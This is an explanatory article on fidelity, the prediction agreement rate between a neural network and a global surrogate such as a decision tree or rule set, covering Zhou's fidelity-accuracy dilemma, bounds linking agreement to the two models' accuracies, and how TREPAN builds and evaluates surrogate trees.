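# Prediction agreement rate as a measure of how faithfully a rule set, tree or other global surrogate copies a neural network

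## What a global surrogate is and what the agreement rate measures

A global surrogate is a simple, readable model, usually a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, built to give the same answers as a neural network, called the source network. People study the surrogate to understand the source network, so it is useful only so far as its answers match the network's. Researchers usually measure this match by the agreement rate, the share of test cases on which both models give the same label. Most papers call this rate "fidelity".

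A decision tree sorts a case by a series of questions about its inputs (is the patient over 60? is the blood pressure above 140?) until it reaches a label at the end of a branch. A rule set assigns labels with statements of the form "if this and that, then ill". A person can follow either by hand. A neural network computes its label through layers of weighted sums, and following those by hand explains very little. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives three reasons. Even the networks of that time had hundreds or thousands of numerical parameters. The effect of one input can depend on the values of others, because the hidden units between input and output combine them. A concept meaningful to a specialist may exist in the network only as a pattern across many hidden units, each of which is also part of other patterns.

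Training a tree directly on the data, without a network, is often the right choice. Craven's case for extraction rests on the problems where networks predict better than trees do. He has in mind readers such as doctors, who may refuse to rely on a diagnostic program until they can see how it reaches its diagnoses, and scientists, who may find in the rules a relationship that nobody had noticed in the data. In *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Diederich (2008) reviews the reasons for extraction that he and two colleagues listed in 1995, and adds engineers who must check a network against a written specification. He notes that extracted rules do not prove that the network meets the specification, but an engineer can compare the rules with it, which he calls "about half-way to software verification".

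All these readers draw conclusions about the network from the tree. Where the two models' predictions differ, those conclusions hold only for the tree.

A global surrogate approximates a model across the entire feature space, meaning all the combinations of input values that could occur (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*). A local explanation describes the model's behaviour only at or near one input. It can give a bank customer the reasons for one loan refusal, whereas a global surrogate has to serve for every applicant. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists a separate measure for the local case, "local output fidelity", which compares the surrogate with the original model only near the chosen input. Older papers can use the terms differently. Craven distinguishes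 "global" methods, which produce rules that lead straight from inputs to outputs, from "local" methods, which produce rules for each unit of the network and then join them up, but both produce what people now call a global surrogate.

### Training on the network's labels

Building a surrogate is like ordinary supervised learning, except that the labels come from the neural network. A tree-learning program ordinarily receives cases with their true labels, such as patient records with diagnoses that later tests confirmed. To make a surrogate, one first runs the records through the trained network, then gives the tree learner the network's labels instead, so if the network labels a healthy patient "ill", the correct answer for the surrogate is also "ill".

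Vidal and Ferry write the task as a search for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$L(g, f) + \lambda R(g)$$

where $f$ is the network, $L$ grows as the surrogate's answers depart from the network's, $R$ grows with the size of the surrogate, and $\lambda$ sets the price of size. The second term is there because a tree with ten thousand branches might match the network beautifully and be no easier to read. True labels appear nowhere in the formula. As the network supplies the labels, one need not stop at the recorded cases either: TREPAN, the tree-extraction algorithm that Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced, also generates new inputs and has the network label them.

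### Agreement rate and accuracy on ten cases

Take $n$ test cases. Write $x_i$ for the inputs of case $i$, $y_i$ for its true label, $f(x_i)$ for the network's label and $g(x_i)$ for the surrogate's. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Then

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

$$\text{accuracy of the surrogate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=y_i]$$

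The two quantities differ only in the term to the right of the equals sign inside the brackets. Replacing $g$ with $f$ in the second line gives the network's accuracy. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, equivalently writes both quantities as one minus the probability of a mismatch.

Suppose ten patients have had a confirmed diagnosis, and both models have labelled them.

| Case | True label | Network | Surrogate | Same label? | Surrogate correct? |
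|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ill | ill | ill | yes | yes |
| 2 | ill | ill | ill | yes | yes |
| 3 | ill | ill | well | no | no |
| 4 | ill | well | ill | no | yes |
| 5 | ill | well | well | yes | no |
| 6 | well | ill | ill | yes | no |
| 7 | well | well | well | yes | yes |
| 8 | well | well | well | yes | yes |
| 9 | well | well | well | yes | yes |
| 10 | well | well | well | yes | yes |

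The models give the same label in eight cases, so the agreement rate is 8/10 = 0.8. The surrogate matches the true label in cases 1, 2, 4 and 7 to 10, so its accuracy is 7/10 = 0.7. The network is correct in cases 1, 2, 3 and 7 to 10, so its accuracy is also 0.7.

The agreement rate and the surrogate's accuracy treat cases 4, 5 and 6 differently. In cases 5 and 6 both models make the same wrong diagnosis. The agreement rate rightly counts these as successes, since a faithful copy has to reproduce the network's mistakes. In case 4 only the surrogate gives the correct diagnosis, which raises its accuracy but lowers its agreement. Such cases create the conflict between accuracy and agreement that is the subject of Zhou's paper. Comparing the two models' accuracy is also no substitute for measuring agreement, because both score 0.7 but give different diagnoses to two patients in ten.

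### The agreement table

A single share does not show which labels the models disagree about. For that one cross-tabulates the network's labels against the surrogate's, and the result is the agreement table. For the ten patients it looks like this:

| | Surrogate: ill | Surrogate: well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network: ill** | 3 (both ill) | 1 (network only) | 4 |
| **Network: well** | 1 (surrogate only) | 5 (both well) | 6 |
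| **Total** | 4 | 6 | 10 |

"Network only" means that only the network gives the label "ill"; here that is case 3. "Surrogate only" is the reverse, case 4. If the letters $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ stand for the four cells, read from left to right and top to bottom, then

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{a+d}{a+b+c+d} = \frac{3+5}{10} = 0.8$$

With more than two labels, the table has a row and a column for each label, and the agreement rate is still the sum of the diagonal divided by the total.

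The table contains no true labels, so neither model's accuracy can be worked out from it. Case 5, an ill patient whom both models label "well", is in the same cell as the four patients who really are well. One practical benefit is that measuring agreement requires no confirmed diagnoses. A hospital with two hundred diagnosed patients and fifty thousand undiagnosed records could measure agreement on all the undiagnosed records, provided they resemble the patients for whom it wants to understand the network.

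The row totals show how often the network gives each label. Any correction for chance agreement starts from the row and column totals.

### Where the measure comes from

Rule extraction grew out of expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by human specialists. Getting those rules from the specialists was slow and expensive. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, described MACIE, which replaced the hand-written rules with a network trained on examples. He demonstrated it by diagnosing faults in an imaginary lemonade factory from eight unreliable readings. MACIE justified its conclusions to the user with if-then rules, which Gallant called amusing because its knowledge base contained no rules. Zhou treats Gallant's 1988 article on these systems as the origin of the field. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou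 and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers, also date the first method to 1988.

Early methods tended to check rules one at a time. Craven describes a later test by Gallant that fixes the inputs a rule mentions, lets the others take any allowed value, and calculates the range of values that could reach the output. The rule passes if the whole range gives the rule's label. The test never passes a false rule, but it can reject a true one because it treats the hidden units as independent, which they usually are not. A guarantee for each rule is stronger than a percentage, but unlike the agreement rate, it does not measure how many of the network's decisions the rules cover together.

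Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified rule-extraction methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use. Weight-reading methods ("decompositional" in the survey) derive rules for each unit from the weights on its connections and then combine them. Query-only methods ("pedagogical") ignore the internal structure. They feed inputs to the network, record the labels it outputs and learn from the pairs. Methods that mix the two approaches are called "eclectic".

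Craven gives an example of weight-reading small enough to do by hand. A network has five inputs, $x_1$ to $x_5$, each 1 for true or 0 for false, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. It outputs "true" when the weighted sum exceeds 9. Three rules describe it. The output is true

- if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all true;
- if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false;
- if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true and $x_5$ is false.

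The second rule holds because the weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 6 + 4 = 10, which is more than 9, and the other inputs can't lower the sum. The rule requires $x_5$, the only input that could lower it, to be false. The rule allows any values for $x_3$ and $x_4$, but $x_3$ can only raise the sum and $x_4$ has no effect.

Together the three rules match the network on all 32 possible inputs, an agreement rate of 1. Deleting the last two rules leaves a shorter surrogate. The network outputs "true" for 8 of the 32 inputs and the remaining rule does so for only 4 of those 8, so the models differ on 4 inputs and the agreement rate is 28/32 = 0.875. The agreement table has 4 inputs in "both true", 4 in "network only", none in "surrogate only" and 24 in "both false", so despite its fairly high agreement rate, the short surrogate misses half of the inputs for which the network outputs "true".

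Exact translation of this kind soon becomes impractical. With $n$ true-or-false inputs there are $3^n$ possible rules, because each input can appear as true, as false or not at all. Five inputs give 243 possible rules, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee a perfect copy either. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that weight-reading methods assume each unit has only a few distinct output values after training. When a unit outputs values in between, the rules only approximate it. Agreement is therefore measured for both kinds of method, and it can be used to compare them on equal terms because the calculation needs only the two sets of labels.

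The 1995 survey also set out four criteria for judging extracted rules. Zhou still called them the prevailing framework in 2004.

| Criterion | Usual definition |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Percentage of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same label |
| Accuracy | Percentage of test cases that the rules label correctly |
| Consistency | Whether rules from different training sessions give the same labels to test cases |
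| Comprehensibility | The number of rules and the number of conditions in each |

Only the first of these compares the rules with the network. Consistency compares one set of extracted rules with another, and two sets could match perfectly while both misrepresent the network. Comprehensibility, as defined here, is a count of symbols. Craven and Shavlik, who used the same definitions of fidelity and accuracy for TREPAN, said they measured tree size because comprehensibility itself was hard to measure.

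The formula for fidelity has hardly changed since. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define "surrogate fidelity" for a three-level decision tree as the average of an indicator that equals 1 when the tree's prediction matches the original model's. This is the first formula above. For models that predict a number instead of a label, they use relative error, because two decimal numbers almost never match exactly. They write that fidelity "is measured by accuracy", and El Mekkaoui and colleagues similarly define it as prediction accuracy with regard to the network's prediction. This wording can mislead, because both mean accuracy against the network's labels rather than the true ones. A reader who finds "surrogate accuracy: 94%" in a results table should check which labels the researchers used.

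Vidal and Ferry distinguish surrogates that match the original model on a finite set of cases from surrogates that provably match it everywhere in a chosen region. They call the second kind "faithful", and cite a method that turns a forest of decision trees into one tree with identical outputs. Most surrogates are of the first kind, so their agreement rate is an estimate from a sample. Even a perfect score on ten thousand test cases doesn't guarantee that the surrogate will match the model on the next input.

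## Deciding whether the task calls for fidelity or accuracy

How to judge a surrogate depends on what it is for. A surrogate that often disagrees with its network may still make excellent diagnoses. It would suit a hospital that only wants good diagnoses from a readable model, but not an engineer checking the network. Zhou came to this problem through a method for extracting rules from groups of neural networks, which he and two colleagues published in 2003. One setting produced rules with high agreement with the networks and moderate accuracy, and another produced rules with moderate agreement and high accuracy. Zhou and his colleagues had not discussed which setting a user should prefer.

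### Zhou's argument

If a network labels a healthy patient "ill", a rule set can match the network on that patient or be correct, but not both. Changing the rule set's label from "ill" to "well" would raise its accuracy and lower its agreement with the network. Zhou concludes that high agreement and high accuracy are sometimes incompatible, and calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong, because elsewhere the same label satisfies both. If the network errs on 3% of cases, a perfect copy of it would be 97% accurate, and a perfectly accurate rule set would agree with it on 97% of cases. The choice matters much more if the network errs on 30% of cases. Zhou suspects that the dilemma also depends on the amount of training data and on how complex the task and the network are, but he leaves that to later work.

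He cites six studies that found that extracted rules can predict new cases better than the network they came from. Pushing such rules towards 100% agreement with the network would lower their accuracy towards the network's.

Zhou proposes separating two goals that he thinks the field had confused. In "rule extraction using neural networks", the goal is an accurate model that people can read, and the network is only a tool for getting one. He considers this the main goal because, like Craven, he sees better predictions as the reason to use a network. Agreement with the network is irrelevant to this goal, so he would drop it as a criterion. In "rule extraction for neural networks", the goal is to understand a particular network, and here he would drop accuracy. He even regards rules that are more accurate than the network as undesirable, because they cannot show how the network works. He keeps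 the other two criteria from the 1995 survey, consistency and comprehensibility, for both goals.

Researchers still use this division. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) follows Zhou in judging one task by fidelity and the other by accuracy on new cases. It places the earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles (models made of many decision trees) in the accuracy group.

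### How the two accuracies limit the agreement rate

Zhou's single test case shows that a conflict exists. A short calculation shows how large it must be. Take a task with two labels, such as "ill" and "well". Each model is either right or wrong on each case, which gives four combinations:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | same label | different labels |
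| **Network wrong** | different labels | same label |

When both are wrong they must give the same label, because there is only one wrong label to give. The models therefore disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. Let $e_f$ be the network's error rate, $e_g$ the surrogate's error rate, and $s$ the share of cases that both get wrong. The network alone is wrong on a share $e_f - s$ of the cases, and the surrogate alone on a share $e_g - s$. Adding these gives

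$$\text{disagreement} = e_f + e_g - 2s$$

For the ten patients in the previous section, both models have an error rate of 0.3 and they share two errors (cases 5 and 6), so their disagreement rate is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. This matches the agreement rate of 0.8.

The share that both get wrong cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, it reaches that limit when the less accurate model repeats every error of the more accurate one. Putting the smaller error rate in place of $s$ gives the least disagreement possible:

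$$\text{disagreement} \ge |e_f - e_g| = |\text{accuracy}_f - \text{accuracy}_g|$$

The share of cases on which two models disagree is at least the difference between their accuracies. If one model errs on 10% of cases and the other on 5%, they disagree on at least 5% and at most 15%. They reach 15% when they share no errors.

With three or more labels, both models can be wrong in different ways, for example when the true label is "flu" and one predicts "cold" and the other "asthma". These cases add to the disagreement, so the equation no longer holds exactly, but the lower limit still does.

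If the models never disagree, they must be equally accurate. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that converts a whole network into a list of rules. The full list always gives the network's label, so it has the same accuracy on test data. Keeping only some of the rules makes the list easier to read but slightly less accurate. Equally accurate models can still disagree, as they do in the ten-patient example.

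### Checking a published table

A reader can use the inequality to check any results table that gives the agreement rate and both accuracies for the same test cases. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, report all three for 29 decision trees on nine data sets. Their source model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. It is not a neural network, but the inequality holds for any two classifiers. The model is hard to read because it has thousands of inputs, such as every Facebook page a user might have liked. The researchers tested whether trees copy it better when they use groups of related inputs, called metafeatures, instead of individual ones. They limited every tree to five levels.

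One of the data sets comes from Libimseti, a Czech social network, and the task is to predict users' gender from the profiles they rated. The logistic regression is 82.71% accurate. The researchers built one tree from the individual ratings and two from metafeatures, which they formed with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and singular value decomposition (SVD).

| Tree built from | Tree's accuracy | Reported agreement | Reported disagreement | Least disagreement possible |
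|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings | 94.38% | 77.18% | 22.82% | 11.67% |
| NMF metafeatures | 87.94% | 94.52% | 5.48% | 5.23% |
| SVD metafeatures | 99.63% | 93.12% | 6.88% | 16.92% |

The three figures in the SVD row cannot all be correct. A tree that is right on 99.63% of users and a model that is right on 82.71% must disagree on at least 16.9% of them. If the model's accuracy and the agreement rate of 93.12% are correct, the tree's accuracy can be at most 82.71 + 6.88 = 89.59%. The figures are averages over five splits into training and test data, but the inequality holds within each split and therefore also for the averages. The row is unchanged in the published version, and we cannot tell from the inequality which figure is wrong.

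The other 28 trees pass, though the disagreement rate for the tree built from individual ratings is just below the upper limit. The tree's error rate is 5.62% and the model's is 17.29%, so they would disagree on 22.91% of users if they shared no errors. The reported disagreement rate is 22.82%. By the identity, both are wrong about fewer than one user in a thousand. That is possible, but very odd for a tree trained to repeat the model's answers, including its mistakes.

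Ramon and colleagues noticed that all three trees were more accurate on Libimseti than the model they were copying. They concluded that this dataset doesn't need a surrogate, since a small tree already predicts better than the full model. But the figures contradict one another, which makes them a weak basis for that conclusion. The main result doesn't depend on Libimseti. On the other eight data sets, the trees built from NMF metafeatures still agreed with the model significantly more often than those built from individual inputs.

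### Whether to drop either criterion

Zhou is right that one criterion must decide between candidate surrogates. Someone who wants to understand the network should not choose a less faithful tree because it predicts more accurately. But the measure that doesn't decide the choice may still be useful, and the identity gives a reason to report it.

In the Facebook data of Ramon and colleagues, where the task is again to predict gender, the logistic regression is 85.22% accurate. The tree built from NMF metafeatures is 79.65% accurate and agrees with it on 81.73% of users. The error rates are 14.78% and 20.35% and the disagreement is 18.27%, so the share that both get wrong is

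$$s = \frac{14.78 + 20.35 - 18.27}{2} = 8.43\%$$

The tree therefore reproduces 8.43 of the model's 14.78 percentage points of error, or 57%. On the users whom the model classifies correctly, the tree agrees with it 86% of the time. This difference matters to an engineer who reads the tree to find the model's mistakes, because the tree gives the correct answer on more than two fifths of them and so does not show the fault. The difference cannot be seen from the 82% agreement rate alone, so the engineer also needs the accuracies of the model and the tree, even though nobody in this situation should try to make the tree more accurate.

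Agreement is also somewhat useful to people who plan to discard the network. By the inequality, a surrogate's accuracy cannot fall below the network's accuracy minus the rate at which the two disagree. In the example of the hospital with thousands of undiagnosed records, if the network is 90% accurate for these patients and the tree agrees with it on 95% of the records, the tree is at least 85% accurate. This figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the network's accuracy. Imitation can also be a good way to train a surrogate. Ramon and colleagues cite earlier work in which rules that copied a better-performing model became more accurate than rules learned from the true labels. But once a hospital has enough true labels to compare candidate trees directly, it should choose by accuracy, as Zhou says.

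### Surrogates for agents

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, applies Zhou's argument to agents, programs that choose a series of actions, for example to drive a car or play a video game. He finds "no coherent halfway point" between the two goals. He says people should judge a readable model by its performance if it will replace the agent, and by its fidelity if the agent stays in use. He considers it a bad result if a model meant to explain the agent performs better than the agent, since it may hide the agent's limitations.

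Both criteria are harder to apply to agents. An agent's actions have no true labels, so Bewley replaces accuracy with expected value, which is roughly the average total reward the surrogate collects when it is in control. Fidelity becomes ambiguous because it depends on the situations in which the surrogate and the original agent are compared. These can be the situations the original gets into, those the surrogate gets into when it is in control, or a set chosen for special interest. The results differ because each action affects what comes next. A surrogate that steers slightly further to the left soon reaches a different stretch of road from the original, and the differences accumulate, which researchers call covariate shift.

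Bewley and colleagues trained decision trees to copy car-driving programs. The largest trees scored above 99.9% on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. In another study, researchers trained a tree to copy an agent that played a Mario game. As the tree grew, its average reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and going from six levels to seven doubled the tree's size without any gain.

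Covariate shift may explain how a tree can match a driver almost perfectly and still crash. Agreement is measured in situations that the original driver gets into. One wrong turn in a thousand can take the car somewhere the original never goes, and the test cases don't cover what the tree does there.

Bewley takes such results as a warning against training for one goal and testing for the other. He writes that researchers who want to interpret an agent should not even think of putting the surrogate in control. This goes too far, for the same reason that Zhou's advice to drop accuracy does. A perfect copy would earn the same reward as the original on average, so if the copy crashes much more often, the two must behave differently somewhere. Letting the copy drive can therefore reveal a difference that is easy to miss in a score of 99.9%. Equal rewards would be much weaker evidence that the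 two behave alike because, as Bewley points out, very different strategies can perform equally well.

Bewley's complaint is stronger where researchers draw conclusions about the agent from a tree they trained for another purpose. In a 2018 study he discusses, the researchers trained a tree on the situations that the tree itself got into, which improved the tree's performance. They then analysed the tree to prove that the original agent was stable and robust. Bewley doubts that such proofs carry over if the original agent meets different situations.

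### When a close copy misses what the network adds

Some readers fit neither of Zhou's goals. Craven's scientists, for example, want to learn about the data, and a surrogate helps them only if it reproduces patterns that the network learned and simpler models missed. In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested whether a surrogate that closely copies the network reproduces those patterns. A later version, *Faithful to What?*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

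The networks in these experiments predict numbers, so Eshbaugh measures the match with $R^2$ instead of an agreement rate. $R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' average squared error to the variance of the values they should match. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average of those values scores 0.

For each of four data sets, Eshbaugh trained an ordinary linear regression and a neural network on the true values, then trained a linear surrogate on the network's outputs. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Eshbaugh calls the surrogate's $R^2$ against the network the "linearity score" because it measures how closely the network resembles a linear model.

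| Data set | Linear regression against truth | Network against truth | Surrogate against truth | Surrogate against network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| California house prices | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The artificial curve is $x \sin(x)$ with some random noise, for values of $x$ between −4 and 4. It is symmetric about zero, so no straight line fits it, and the surrogate fails completely. The insurance data are the most instructive because there the surrogate looks good. It captures 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, yet it predicts actual costs no better than the linear regression does. The network's whole advantage over linear regression is in the part that the surrogate misses. (Eshbaugh's text puts this surrogate's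 score against the truth at 0.67, but that is the linearity score for concrete. Both of the paper's results tables have 0.78.)

One can predict this loss. If the network's errors are uncorrelated with its own outputs and with the surrogate's, then

$$R^2(\text{surrogate, truth}) = R^2(\text{surrogate, network}) \times R^2(\text{network, truth})$$

For the insurance data, the linearity score times the network's score is 0.92 × 0.87 = 0.80, and the reported score is 0.78. The product is 0.57 against a reported 0.58 for concrete, and 0.55 against 0.57 for house prices. A surrogate with a linearity score of 0.92 therefore loses about 8% of the network's score. That loss is large relative to the network's lead over linear regression, which was only 0.09.

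The abstract of *Faithful to What?* also reports that several high-fidelity surrogates did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. This finding carries less weight because the differences in the 2025 results are about 0.01 or smaller, and the design makes them almost inevitable. Linear regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on the training data, so a linear surrogate cannot beat it there and has little room to do so on new data. A decision tree does not have this limit and might capture some of what the network adds beyond a linear model.

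A surrogate can agree with a network on most cases and still miss what the network discovered. Suppose a network is 90% accurate and a small tree trained directly on the true labels is 87% accurate. A surrogate tree that agrees with the network on 95% of cases could have any accuracy from 85% to 95%, so it could be less accurate than the directly trained tree. A scientist who wants to use the surrogate to learn what the network discovered should therefore compare the accuracy of the two trees, then check whether the surrogate agrees with the network on the cases that the network gets right and the directly trained tree gets wrong.

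## Building a surrogate and measuring its agreement, with TREPAN as the example

TREPAN (short for "trees parroting networks"), an algorithm by Craven and Shavlik, is an example of how researchers build a surrogate and measure its agreement with a network. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works on almost any classifier. Craven tested most of its parts separately in his thesis.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

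An ordinary tree learner has less data to work with as the tree gets deeper. If 300 patients go through four questions that each split them evenly, only about 19 reach each branch, and the learner has to use those 19 to choose the fifth question. TREPAN avoids this shortage by using the network as an oracle, which can label any input. When too few of the relabelled training cases reach a branch, TREPAN generates new inputs, called queries, for the network to label. In the published experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

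TREPAN generates an input by drawing a value for each feature from that feature's marginal distribution, which describes how often each value occurs regardless of the other features. For a feature with a few possible values, it uses the frequencies in the training data. For a continuous feature such as age, it places a small bell curve on every observed value and adds up the curves (kernel density estimation). The input must also satisfy the tests that lead to the branch. On a branch for patients over 60 with blood pressure above 140, TREPAN draws an age above 60, a blood pressure above 140, and the other features as usual.

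Drawing each feature's value separately ignores how the features are related, so an artificial patient can be both male and pregnant. Craven later tried to reduce this problem by re-estimating the distributions from the training cases on each branch. The resulting trees did not agree with their networks any better than before on any of six data sets.

A TREPAN tree can use m-of-n questions, where the answer is "yes" if at least $m$ of $n$ conditions hold, for example at least two of "over 60", "smoker" and "high blood pressure". A tree that tests one feature at a time needs several questions to express the same thing. To build an m-of-n question, TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's labels. It then adds conditions one by one, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one, so 2-of-{a, b} can become 2-of-{a, b, c} or 3-of-{a, b, c}.

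These questions make it harder to draw inputs, because an input can satisfy them in more than one way. Craven works through a branch that requires $x_1 > 0.4$ and at least one of the conditions "$x_1 < 0.6$" and "$x_2$ is true". Before these constraints, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ is true half the time. Once $x_1$ is above 0.4, the two conditions have probabilities 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one of them in that ratio, with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5, and draws an input that satisfies it without enforcing the other.

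In Craven's own example, this procedure does not reproduce the joint distribution of the features under the constraints, although he writes that it does. Both conditions hold in 2/5 of the inputs that TREPAN draws. If one drew inputs freely and discarded those that broke the constraints, both would hold in 1/4 of the remainder. TREPAN therefore generates too many inputs that satisfy more conditions than they need to. Nobody has measured how much this affects the trees, but it is one reason not to measure agreement on TREPAN's own queries.

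### Which branch to split, and when to stop

Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN grows the tree best-first, always splitting the branch end, or node, with the highest priority:

$$\text{priority}(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

Here $\text{reach}(N)$ is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node $N$, and $\text{fidelity}(N)$ is the agreement rate among them. Take a small tree with three ends:

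| Node | Reach | Fidelity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005 |

TREPAN splits B first, although four times as many inputs reach A. The priorities add up to 0.055, the whole tree's disagreement rate on these inputs, so its agreement rate is 94.5%. Each priority is the most that further splits below that node could add to the agreement rate. The actual gain may be much smaller if no simple question separates the inputs at B.

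Craven found almost no difference in agreement on six data sets between trees grown best-first and trees grown one whole level at a time. The practical benefit of best-first growth is finer control over the tree's size, since the user can stop after any number of questions.

TREPAN has two rules for when to stop growing the tree. The first turns a node into a leaf once there is high confidence that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same label. The published experiments required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs share a label. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 inputs with identical labels are enough, but an exact calculation requires 59. The second rule limits the number of questions in the tree. Craven and Shavlik set this limit at 15.

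### The published results

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets. The first task was to diagnose heart disease (303 patients, 13 features). The second was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (468 examples, 57 features), and the third was to recognise DNA that codes for proteins (20,000 examples, 64 features). The fourth was to predict the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (435 members, 15 features), which they made harder by removing one especially informative vote.

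They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. For protein coding they used four parts. For comparison, they also trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3 trees directly on the true labels. C4.5 is a standard learner that splits on one feature at a time, while ID2-of-3 splits on m-of-n conditions. All figures are percentages on the test parts.

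| Data set | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | TREPAN agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both other kinds on every data set, and the differences were statistically significant on all but promoters. Craven and Shavlik conclude that the trees closely approximate their networks. That is generous for the promoter trees, which gave a different label from the network in one case out of seven. Some of the agreement in the last column would arise between any two models this accurate, and a later section calculates how much.

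The next table gives the average size of the trees. A question about one feature counts as one symbol, and an m-of-n question counts as $n$ symbols.

| Data set | TREPAN questions | C4.5 questions | ID2-of-3 questions | TREPAN symbols | C4.5 symbols | ID2-of-3 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 47.5 |
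| Protein coding | 10.0 | 155.0 | 66.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 | 455.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 77.3 |

TREPAN's trees always have the fewest questions, but they have the fewest symbols only on protein coding. On promoters, they have more than twice as many symbols as C4.5's trees.

In his thesis a year later, Craven reported agreement of 96.0% for heart disease, 89.1% for promoters, 94.1% for protein coding and 96.8% for voting. He had raised the minimum number of cases per question to 10,000 and the size limit to 31 questions. He had also changed the algorithm to search more widely for m-of-n questions and to choose the tree's size using held-out data, so we can't attribute the improvement to any single change.

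### Whether the queries help

Craven also ran TREPAN without queries, so it had only the training cases, labeled by the network. Agreement fell for heart disease, promoters and a new task, predicting which syllables of English words carry the stress. It hardly changed for voting or for protein coding, where 20,000 examples leave little need for more. On the sixth data set, on telephone line faults, agreement rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Many features in the telephone data depend on one another, and Craven thinks the queries had lowered agreement because they didn't reflect those dependencies. When he drew queries uniformly, making every possible value equally likely, the telephone trees became much worse still.

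Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, draw queries from a distribution that can capture some of these connections, a mixture of bell-shaped clusters fitted to the training data. In twelve comparisons, their trees matched the original models better than trees from CART, another standard learner, though sometimes by a small margin. They measured the match by F-score, not agreement rate. For neural networks, their trees scored 0.956 against CART's 0.949 on breast-cancer data, and 0.997 against 0.964 on skin-disease data. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, which uses learning theory to calculate how many queries to make and how large a tree to allow.

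Many current surrogates use no queries. The code in *ReasonX* (2026) trains a network, has it label the training data, and fits a standard tree with at most three levels to those labels. *NN2Rules* uses the name TREPAN for a tree built from relabelled training data alone, so readers who find a "TREPAN" score in a results table should check whether the algorithm made any queries. Someone building a surrogate can fit trees with and without queries and keep the one that agrees better with the network on real cases set aside for that choice.

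### Fixing the network's labels

A classification network usually outputs a number, such as a 0.62 probability of illness, and a threshold turns that number into a label. Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that a threshold of 0.5 gives outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 the same label. The surrogate has to copy the effect of the threshold too. If a hospital refers every patient whose output exceeds 0.2, it should use 0.2 both to produce the surrogate's training labels and to measure agreement. Changing the threshold afterwards would change the network's labels but not the surrogate's, and so change the agreement rate.

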